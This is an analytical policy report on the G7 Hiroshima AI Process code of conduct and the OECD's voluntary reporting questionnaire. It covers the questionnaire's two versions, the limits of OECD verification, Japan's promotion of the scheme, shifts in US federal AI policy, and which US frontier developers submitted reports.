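# The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework and US frontier AI developers

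## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process is an initiative on advanced AI that the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, began at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. In October 2023 the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Its 11 actions range from testing models for dangerous capabilities to supporting digital literacy. Since 7 February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, has run the reporting framework, a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the code. When it opened the questionnaire, the OECD (2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that had pledged to complete it. These include frontier developers, the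 companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

No law obliges companies to answer the OECD's questionnaire. The arrangement matters for American companies because the G7's code and the questionnaire can stay in place even if federal commitments on AI safety weaken. Its value depends on what the OECD asks and what it does with the answers.

### From the summit to the questionnaire

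*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution assessment by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), traces the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to the rapid spread of generative AI in the months before the summit. On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a short set of guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI, and the code, which gives longer guidance, came out with them. In December the G7's digital ministers combined both with an OECD report on generative AI and a programme of joint projects in a "Comprehensive Policy Framework".

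The code included no way to check who followed it, only a promise that the G7 would develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and others. Italy, which took over the G7 presidency in 2024, made that promise a priority. G7 ministers committed to a monitoring mechanism in their Trento Declaration of March 2024, their working group asked the OECD to design one, and G7 leaders repeated the commitment at their summit in Apulia.

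The OECD's page *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations in the task force that advised on the draft questionnaire. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's cloud business, along with a few outsiders such as the French national metrology laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Most of the large American developers therefore advised on questions they would later answer. This is common practice for voluntary standards and probably helped persuade the companies to take part, but it may also be one reason the questions are gentle.

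The OECD then piloted the questionnaire from July to 6 September 2024. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations took part from 10 countries: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI auditing. Their answers stayed private because the OECD collected them only to improve the form. The draft they filled in, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), mixed yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions.

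After the OECD presented the results in September, the G7 set out the remaining work. The OECD was to compare the draft with other reporting schemes and remove any overlap, build an online form, and propose a brand to help the public recognise participants. Version 1 of the questionnaire opened around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It did not include the draft's multiple-choice questions, which returned only in the 2026 revision.

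### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* applies to "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", and any organisation, public or private, may endorse it. In plain words, the actions fall into these groups:

- **Risk.** Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during release (Action 1), and go on looking for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse afterwards (Action 2).
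- **Openness.** Publish what each significant new system can and cannot do (Action 3), share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers (Action 4), and disclose the organisation's own governance and risk policies (Action 5).
- **Security and data.** Protect models against theft and insiders (Action 6), and take care over training data, personal data and intellectual property (Action 11).
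- **Marking and standards.** Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example by watermarks (Action 7), and support international technical standards (Action 10).
- **Research and public benefit.** Put research on safety and societal risks first (Action 8), and direct AI at problems such as climate, health and education (Action 9).

Action 1 is the longest and the most directly relevant to frontier developers. It lists seven kinds of risk that testing should address: help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; dangers to health and safety, including control of critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias and discrimination; threats to democratic values; and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or sector. The list was fairly advanced for an intergovernmental text in late 2023, and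 much of it reappears in the companies' own safety policies.

The code's wording is weak, even for a voluntary text. Organisations "commit to devote attention" to the seven risks, but only "as appropriate". They "should" publish transparency reports, but the G7 merely encourages them to consider rewarding outsiders who find flaws. In the code's firmest passage, the G7 writes that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights, and calls such uses "not acceptable". The passage is general and sets no test for when a system has reached that point. The G7 also presented the code as a stopgap for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

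### How version 1 works

The OECD sorted the 11 actions into seven themes, each with its own section of questions. Each section heading in the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* lists the actions that the section covers.

| Section of version 1 | Questions | Actions of the code | What organisations describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How they define risks, test systems and use outside experts |
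| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How they act on test results and protect data, privacy and models |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | What they publish about their systems and training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Who is responsible for risk, and how they handle and share incidents |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | How users can recognise AI and AI-generated content |
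| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | What research they do or pay for |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | What they do for education and public benefit |

The first four sections contain 29 of the 39 questions. Standards (Action 10) come up in five sections, while Actions 3, 8 and 9 each appear in only one. In version 1, the OECD does not ask by name about weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities or self-replication, so a company can answer all 39 questions without addressing the risks at the top of the G7's own list.

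An organisation may report if its home jurisdiction belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental forum), or adheres to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. There is no threshold of size or capability. According to Bogen and colleagues, both developers and deployers of "advanced AI systems" qualify, and the OECD defines such systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, which would include a spam filter. The code itself refers more narrowly to the most advanced foundation models. This difference explains why consultancies and telephone companies report on the same form as OpenAI.

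The organisation then completes the form online. Some questions begin with a yes or no, and most call for free text. The OECD set no page limit or format, and let each organisation choose whether to write about a particular model, company-wide practice or both. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, whose instructions still describe the older form, estimates that the work takes three to four hours, depending on how easily the organisation can gather the information. It tells participants to leave out confidential or proprietary data.

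Many of the 39 questions have several parts. Question 1e, for instance, covers the use of risk metrics and their caveats, whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and whether the organisation rewards people who do. Question 2g, on information security, has five numbered parts. An organisation can therefore respond to a question while addressing only one part of it.

Before submitting, the organisation ticks a statement that its information is accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the full report on its website. The first deadline was 15 April 2025, and since then organisations have been able to submit at any time. At the launch, the OECD said that organisations were "welcome" to update their reports annually, but its rules for participants require completion at least every 12 months. Organisations that lapse can be removed from the list of participants.

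### What the OECD checks, and what a listing means

Under OECD rules, the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, checks that a reporting organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that links and other supporting materials open. The Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions."

So the Secretariat can catch an empty box or a dead link, but it does not look for vague or false answers. An answer by reference, which points to another document without stating the practice itself, passes as long as the link works. The linked document may be far more detailed than anything a company would write in a form, but the reader has to find the relevant passage, and the company can change the page after the OECD has published the report. Bogen and colleagues raise the problem of changing pages and recommend that companies answer within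 the form, even if that means copying text from elsewhere.

Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP Brand", a public list on the OECD's website with their names, logos and reports. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement of the organisation's practices or systems nor a certificate that the organisation complies with the code. A separate OECD disclaimer adds that participation does not amount to compliance or equivalence with other frameworks, so a company cannot present its report as proof that it meets a legal duty in Europe, for example. Neither the code nor the questionnaire rests on binding law, as lawyers at the firm Covington pointed out on their blog Inside Global Tech at the launch.

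The OECD's one sanction is to remove an organisation from the list. It may do so if the organisation comes from an ineligible jurisdiction, goes more than a year without submitting a new report, or ignores a request for a supplementary submission. It may also remove an organisation that has acted inconsistently with its own report or supplied information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge. Only this last ground concerns the substance of a report, yet the Secretariat declines to verify what companies write, so someone else, perhaps a journalist, a researcher or a former employee, has to notice the discrepancy. The rules do not specify a body to judge such a case or a procedure for bringing one. The OECD may ask a company for non-public supporting information, which would help in an inquiry, but the rules do not specify when it would do so.

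### The questions that allow a comparison

Three questions in version 1 come closest to what an outsider would want to know about a frontier developer: what it considers too dangerous, how it tests a model before release, and how it keeps the model from being stolen.

In **Question 1a**, the OECD asks how the organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". The word "unreasonable" comes from Action 1, under which testing should help to ensure that systems do not pose unreasonable risks, but the G7 does not define it there. Version 1 leaves the definition to each company. One can reply with a list of risk categories and another with a precise level of capability beyond which it will not release a model without further safeguards. Developers that have a frontier safety framework (a company's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it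 tests for and what it does when a model has them) can use it to answer the question if they choose.

In **question 1c**, the OECD asks organisations how they test their systems before release, for example by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. The tests are meant to evaluate, in the OECD's words, "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". A company need not give results, name the person who decides on release or say which result would stop a release. In question 3a, the OECD asks whether the organisation's public documents include test results, but does not ask for the results themselves.

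**Question 2g.ii** deals with model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The OECD asks how the organisation protects its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets, for example by limiting access to unreleased weights. It also asks what measures ensure that weights, algorithms, servers and datasets are stored and worked on in a secure environment with limited access. This is the most concrete of the three questions, and the one where a company has a good reason to withhold details, since a full account of its defences would help an attacker.

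The last two questions in the set cover incidents. In **question 4e**, organisations describe how they share relevant information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse with others. In **question 4f**, which overlaps with 4e, the OECD asks whether and how they share information on incidents with relevant stakeholders, "as appropriate", and whether they report such information publicly. Only the part about public reporting can be answered with a plain yes or no. Neither question requires a company to list its past incidents.

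### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers under the French presidency, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* records that participants in the first round wanted ready-made response options, drop-down menus and separate modules for different roles, and suggested updating the questions every year. Bogen and colleagues observed that many questions in version 1 amount to "Does your organization do X?" and so drew out little about how a company does it. They recommended a mix of structured and open questions and clear guidance on which questions apply to whom. The OECD said the purpose of the revision was to extend the scheme beyond large model developers, above all to small and medium-sized firms.

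The result, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions in the same seven sections. It is hardly shorter, because most questions now have lettered follow-ups. A typical question has a list of boxes to tick and then a field for explanation. The boxes save small firms a good deal of drafting, and readers can see which ones a company left unticked. In a free-text answer, nobody can tell whether a company leaves out independent red-teaming because it has none or because it did not think to mention it. However, a tick takes no effort and carries no detail, and for the security questions the OECD lets respondents skip the lists and describe their approach in general terms.

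At the start of the form, each organisation now says whether it is a model developer, an application developer (a firm that builds products on models) or a deployer (one that puts such products to use). Symbols beside each question show which of the three the OECD recommends it for. Most questions carry all three symbols. Only question 18, on the sources of training data, is recommended for model developers alone, and other organisations may still answer it.

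For the five questions above, the revision cuts both ways:

- **Risk definitions (1a, now 1 and 1A).** One of the boxes under question 1 is for organisations that set thresholds of dangerous capability which, once reached, require safeguards. It mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy, so these risks from the code at last appear in the form. Question 1A then asks how the organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks count as "unreasonable". The OECD refers here to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledges that companies made at the Seoul summit of 2024. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision criteria instead.
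- **Testing (1c, now 2 and 2A).** Organisations tick the methods they use and indicate whether a government AI safety or security institute takes part in outside red-teaming. In 2A they describe who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence that person or body needs, and which safeguards must be in place first. This goes well beyond version 1.
- **Model weights (2g.ii, now 11.C and 11.E).** A list of boxes covers such measures as access logs, secure storage and specialised security hardware. The open question that follows asks for the main security measures and for those specific to particularly sensitive assets, and it no longer mentions weights by name.
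- **Incidents (4e and 4f, now 3 to 3D).** A table shows which groups can use an organisation's reporting channels, always or case by case, and 3D asks what type of information it shares. Public disclosure, which had its own sentence in 4f, has become one box in 3C. The form marks required questions with an asterisk, and 3C has none.

AI agents, which plan and act with some autonomy and use software tools, are a new topic on the form. The G7's 2023 code refers to the effects of "tool use" but not to agents. In question 14, organisations say whether they develop or deploy agentic systems and, if so, which controls they apply: limits on what an agent may do, human approval or interruption, monitoring, and logs of its actions. They can also tick "not currently implemented", but they have no text field to explain how the controls work. Elsewhere the OECD asks about risks from several agents interacting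 (question 2), emergency controls that can stop an agent mid-task (question 13) and notice to users when a system acts on their behalf (question 26).

Version 2.0 drops some of version 1's vocabulary. In version 1, the list of research fields in question 6a included "bias and disinformation" and "fairness". The corresponding list in question 28 of version 2.0 has "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity" instead. Two questions in version 1 referred to the UN Sustainable Development Goals, which Action 9 of the code also names. The question that replaced them refers to "societal or public benefits". The OECD (2026) announcement describes the revision in terms of access, roles, tools and new technology, and does not mention these wording changes.

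The numbering and form of the questions both changed between version 1 and version 2.0, so a reader who wants to know what changed within a company over the year has to match the answers in its two reports by hand. The OECD's checks have not changed. Under its published rules, which in mid-2026 appeared under the heading of the version 2.0 pilot, the OECD's Secretariat confirms eligibility, completeness and working links, but leaves readers to judge the substance of the reports.

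## Japan's part, and the change in Washington

The G7 designed the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which Japan has worked hard for, before Washington changed course on AI safety. The OECD opened the framework's questionnaire on 7 February 2025, eighteen days after President Trump revoked the main US order on AI safety. Most of what companies had owed the federal government was a different kind of disclosure, so the timing is weak evidence that Japan kept American companies to norms that Washington had given up.

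| Date | Washington | Japan, the G7 and the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | | G7 leaders begin the Hiroshima AI Process |
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | G7 leaders welcome the code |
| March 2024 | | G7 ministers promise a monitoring mechanism, under Italy's presidency |
| May 2024 | | Japan launches the Friends Group |
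| December 2024 | | The G7 finalises the reporting framework |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | |
| February 2025 | | The OECD opens version 1; the Friends Group meets in Tokyo |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute | Reporting companies meet officials and researchers in Tokyo |
| February and March 2026 | | Events in New Delhi and Tokyo promote the framework |
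| May 2026 | Trump drops an order on voluntary model review | The OECD launches version 2.0 in Paris |
| June 2026 | Trump signs a revised order | |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | |

### What Washington asked for, and who got to see it

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to share information on risks with governments and with one another, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do. Eight more firms, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, signed similar commitments that September. According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, companies would face no penalty for breaking them.

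Several actions in the G7's code overlap with the listed commitments, and the White House said at the time that it wanted the commitments to support Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process. The norms that Japan supposedly held American firms to were therefore at least partly American in origin.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on the day the G7 leaders welcomed the code, added a legal duty to report. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a very high threshold at the time, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of their red-team tests. The public did not see this information. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

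The revocation ended the legal duty but did not affect the promises the companies had made in July 2023. The administration that received those promises was gone, but the companies had said they would keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

The US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department, had always relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to focus on national security risks and the competitiveness of American AI. Voluntary testing continued, so testing changed less than the loss of the word "safety" suggests. Both before and after the change, outsiders learned the results only if the company or the government testers chose to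 publish them.

In late May 2026, Trump dropped an order on the day he was due to sign it. The order would have let federal agencies review models before release if the developer agreed. He told journalists that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Samir Jain of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology suggested to CIO Dive that Anthropic's April preview of its Mythos model, which had raised cybersecurity concerns, probably contributed to the idea of federal vetting.

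Trump revived the idea within two weeks, when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months ago* (2026) reports that the final order gave the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft, after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers.

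Trump did not present this as a return to Biden's approach. In the opening section of his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he credits his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that its predecessor had placed on AI developers. Yet the federal government was again asking to examine frontier models before their public release. It was also more secretive about the process than before, and outsiders could see neither the test results nor the rules. In a coalition letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged the president to publish the review framework.

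Then, on 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on what the White House now calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

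1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator.

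The accord does not create a common auditor or testing method. It is more demanding than the OECD's questionnaire in that an outsider has to examine a company's controls, whereas the OECD's staff accept the company's description of them without checking it. But none of the accord's four layers, as Business Standard describes them, involves publishing anything. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories.

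The promises of July 2023 are the closest of these federal arrangements to the reporting framework, because only they included regular public reports. The order that Trump revoked had given the government technical information that outsiders never saw. Companies' answers on the OECD's website describe their practices in general terms and cannot replace that information, though they are useful for a different purpose. American developers' current obligations to publish come from state and European law.

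### Japan's circle of friends and partners

Since 2023, Japan's contribution has been mostly diplomatic. At an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Friends Group, which governments join voluntarily to support the Hiroshima AI Process. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reported more than 49 member countries and regions. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Members endorse the spirit of the process, but joining does not oblige them to make their companies report.

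Japan later added the Partners Community, a group of companies and international bodies that helps the governments carry out the process. Bogen and colleagues counted 27 partners. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), records that ten more organisations, including CAIDP itself, joined in October 2025. By March 2026 there were 38 partners. The American partners include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

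Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which is responsible for telecommunications, leads this work. It runs a website for the process and convened the first in-person meeting of the Friends Group in Tokyo in February 2025. Participants heard about the launch of the questionnaire there, according to the ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*. The leading figure in this work is Yoichi Iida. The title page of *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) lists three posts that he held at once: special adviser to the minister, chair of the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and chair of the Friends Group. Because he held all three, it is sometimes hard to distinguish Japanese policy from the OECD's.

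At a meeting in Tokyo in November 2025, Iida explained the ministry's aims for the reporting framework. He said the G7 set it up so that companies would observe the code in practice. Companies report on their own efforts, which lets users and policymakers see the information, and he said the resulting trust is good for business. He hoped the framework would become a global standard open to companies everywhere. The account of his speech in Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) does not specifically discuss American developers. Much of the speech concerned Japanese firms, for which writing a report in English is a considerable burden.

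The University of Tokyo had produced a handbook to help them, with a worksheet of template answers. Arisa Ema, who led that work, also recruited participants herself, and the representative of the AI company ABEJA said that her invitation had prompted his firm to take part. A manager at the telephone company KDDI recommended having ChatGPT write the first draft, since the task was largely to rearrange information that the company had already published. (That advice also suggests how little a report need cost a company that discloses nothing new.)

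This effort had the most success in Japan. According to Bogen and colleagues, nine of the 24 reports that the OECD had received by late November 2025 came from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones. Microsoft, the only American company on the Tokyo programme, sent Haruki Kojima from its Japanese subsidiary. Kojima said that preparing the report had helped Microsoft take stock of its own practices, and that a common vocabulary lets people inside and outside a company discuss AI governance on the same footing.

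Microsoft also helped promote the framework abroad. On 17 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, it co-hosted a session on the framework with the OECD, the Japanese ministry and the Indian IT company Infosys, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). The session lasted under an hour and covered how common reporting practices could support national policies. Japan was working there with an American developer that already favoured the scheme, rather than pressing a reluctant one.

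A month later the Friends Group met in Tokyo again, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. The ministry counted 190 participants, including 32 partner organisations. Japan was the only G7 member among the nine countries that took part at ministerial level. The others were Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland. The OECD announced the pilot of version 2.0 at the meeting, and Japan hosted two days of discussion that ended in an action plan for the coming year.

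The plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) broadly shows what American companies had agreed to do for Japan. It lists Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the leaders of seminars and other exchanges on AI governance. In the annex on individual projects, Anthropic mentions its system cards and its frontier safety framework, which it says it reports on through the HAIP questionnaire. Google points to its model cards, and Microsoft offers to share its governance practices and run training courses. The plan names OpenAI only in the part on spreading the use of AI, with no entry in the annex, and does not mention Amazon.

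Nearly everything the US developers offered was something they already did or had good commercial reasons to do. The framework is voluntary, and neither Japan nor the OECD gained a new way to check on them.

### Japan's AI law and the code

Japan chose a lighter approach than giving the code legal force at home, which could have reached American firms through the Japanese market. On 28 May 2025, the Diet passed a law to promote AI. *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは*, a set of slides from that July (Ema, 2025), describes the two articles that bear on the Hiroshima process. Under Article 13, the government is to draw up guidelines in keeping with the spirit of international norms. Under Article 16, it gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and gives developers and users guidance and advice.

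The G7's code is an obvious candidate for the "international norms", but Article 13, as Ema summarises it, does not name the code. In its AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024, the government explicitly asks developers of advanced AI systems to follow the Hiroshima code, but the guidelines have no legal force.

The AI law has no penalties either, although companies are expected to cooperate when the government collects information or investigates. That expectation may well extend to an American company that offers its models in Japan, but it does not oblige the company to complete the OECD's questionnaire, and completing the questionnaire does not fulfill any duty under the law. Ema said at the November meeting that reporting does not directly count as compliance but helps a company prepare for what it may have to disclose.

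Some firms seem to be reporting partly in anticipation of later Japanese policy. At the same meeting, Miho Naganuma of the technology company NEC said that discussions in the Hiroshima process were very likely to align with that policy, and that NEC wanted a say in them from the start. Ema suggests in the slides that the framework may in effect become the standard for AI disclosure in Japan. That has not happened, but if it did, American companies with large Japanese customers would have a stronger reason to keep reporting.

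### What the companies said in private

The best evidence on why companies took part comes from Ema and two other Japanese researchers, Fumiko Kudo and Toshiya Jitsuzumi, who approached the first 19 organisations to report. Eleven agreed to an interview, of which seven were Japanese (KDDI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Rakuten) and four American (Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google). Anthropic was among the eight they had not managed to interview by late June (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2025). The researchers' slides of 18 July, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), thank Anthropic for cooperating in the interviews, but Ema's list ten days later omits it again, so it is unclear whether the company ever gave an interview.

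The researchers interviewed each company online in April and May 2025, for roughly 30 to 45 minutes. They usually spoke to the people who had drafted the reports, but in a few cases only to someone at the company's Japanese branch. Interviewees spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity, which probably made them franker, but readers cannot tell which views came from OpenAI or Google and which from a Japanese telephone company.

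The companies turned out to be writing for five different audiences:

- **International bodies.** Some companies wanted the OECD and G7 governments to see them as leaders in responsible AI, and hoped that the questionnaire would fit with national laws and so reduce their paperwork.
- **National policymakers.** Others wanted to earn regulators' trust, show that they were ready for future oversight and influence the rules.
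- **Business customers and technical partners.** These readers need details of testing and risk controls when they choose a supplier or sign a contract.
- **The general public.** Here the researchers include shareholders and students looking for jobs, and the companies' aim was a good reputation.
- **Their own staff.** Many interviewees said that collecting the answers had made departments talk to each other and clarified who was responsible for what.

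These aims call for different kinds of report. A regulator may want to know who can stop a release, while a job-seeker wants something short and readable. The researchers think this partly explains why the reports ranged from about 10 pages to about 60. They proposed that each company state at the top of its report whom it is writing for.

Interviewees also complained that they were unsure what some of the form's questions meant, how much detail to give, and whether to write about one model or the whole company. Some only had to rearrange published material, while others had to collect new information. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to their own departments. A few interviewees liked the vagueness because it let very different organisations take part. One thought companies would take the framework much more seriously if shareholders and institutional investors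 valued it.

On 3 June 2025 the researchers presented their results at the University of Tokyo to most of the interviewees. Officials from the communications ministry and the Cabinet Office also attended, as did Japan's AI Safety Institute and academic experts. Iida opened the meeting. Some participants objected strongly when the researchers showed criteria for evaluating reports and a sample ranking. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so it is again unclear whether the objectors were American.

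The case against scoring has some merit. A company that sells to other businesses may have good reasons to disclose different things from one that sells to consumers, and a crude score could be unfair to it. Ema and colleagues argued that companies would write to improve their scores, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. They also feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part in a voluntary scheme. They concluded that the framework should give credit for openness, and that audits might belong in a separate mechanism.

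Still, the objection suits the companies. The OECD does not assess the substance of reports, and if outsiders don't compare them either, a company faces no consequences for a thin one. The researchers did not oppose all comparison, since they wanted evaluations that took each company's circumstances into account. But the preference for avoiding rankings spread beyond them. When Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, held an event on the framework in Vancouver that July, its summary listed avoiding ranking schemes among the main tasks ahead.

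At that event, Ema and colleagues proposed dividing the work of keeping reports truthful. Safety institutes would advise companies on how to write accurately, journalists and researchers would look for false claims, and government agencies and courts would forbid "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". That phrase is standard in American consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. So if an American developer published something false in its report, the authority best placed to act would be in Washington, and Japan would have no role in enforcement.

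None of the motives the researchers report concerns the change of policy in Washington. The interviews took place three to four months after Trump revoked Biden's order, but the researchers do not seem to have asked about the change. Their published sample of questions covers incentives, audiences and, for interviewees at organisations based in Japan, the Japanese AI bill.

### Whose framework is it?

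The questionnaire was agreed before the administration changed in Washington, so neither Japan nor anyone else created it to make up for a US retreat. The OECD's pilot ended two months before the US election. *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the final agreement to December 2024, when Biden was still president. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), submitted in August 2024, already proposed ways to develop the process into a common framework.

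Japan did not build the reporting framework alone. Securing the code in 2023 was the hard political step, but Italy and the OECD added the monitoring later, and the Japanese ministry itself credits Italy's presidency with advancing the work. According to *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, in the French magazine Alliancy, OECD deputy secretary-general Yasushi Masaki acknowledged when he presented version 2.0 in Paris that only 25 companies had reported in the first year.

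Version 2.0 was launched during France's G7 presidency, which apparently also brought in many of the participants. When the OECD announced the new form, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report on it. Many are French, including Capgemini, Criteo, Mistral AI and the Paris transport operator RATP, and seven are Japanese companies. Host governments seem to be good at signing up their own firms, but that doesn't mean they can influence firms from other countries.

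A more defensible version of the claim is that Japan kept the framework going after January 2025, which gave American companies a place to keep answering questions about norms their own government no longer promoted. The meetings in Tokyo and New Delhi, the handbook and the growth of the two groups support this. Japanese officials also present the framework as more than publicity. In its December 2024 announcement, the ministry called it a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance" with the code, a stronger claim than any the OECD makes for it.

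There is little sign that Japan saw American developers as its target. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi came closest to the subject in her March 2026 message to the Friends Group, when she noted that "leading global companies at the forefront of AI innovation" had joined as partners (Takaichi, 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). She did not name the companies, mention Washington or suggest that anyone should hold them to account. Even if Japanese officials had considered such language, they would have had good reasons to avoid it, since Japan depends on the United States for its security and wants American AI companies to invest.

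Washington's view of the framework is harder to establish. The OECD launched version 1 around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The most relevant federal text is the AI Action Plan, which the administration released on 23 July 2025 with three executive orders on government purchasing, data centres and exports. The law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) summarises the package. In one passage of the plan, the administration names the OECD and the G7 among the international bodies that have proposed frameworks for AI, and complains that too many such efforts have led to burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. The complaint could easily apply to the Hiroshima code, but the passage does not single it out, and it is unclear whether the administration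 has ever taken a position on the questionnaire itself.

That ambiguity has probably helped. An American administration hostile to foreign regulation has little to object to in a voluntary form that takes little effort to complete and that nobody grades. For the same reason, Japan can do little to influence a developer that decides to stop reporting. It can decline to invite the company to Tokyo, and the OECD can remove the company's logo from a web page.

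## Which companies reported and which did not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in 2025. By the end of November 2026, all but Amazon had reported again on version 2.0, although the evidence for Google is indirect. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have never reported. No new American frontier developer has joined since the framework's first year.

The table is based on the 30 November 2026 copy of the OECD's list of submitted reports. The pledges come from OECD announcements in February 2025 and May 2026.

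| Company | Country | Pledged, February 2025 | First-round report | Pledged, May 2026 | Second-round report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | US | Yes | 31 October 2025 | Yes | None |
| Anthropic | US | Yes | 15 April 2025 | No | 2 October 2026 |
| Google | US | Yes | 18 April 2025 | Probably | 2 October 2026 (almost certainly) |
| Meta | US | No | None | No | None |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | 15 April 2025 | Yes | 2 October 2026 |
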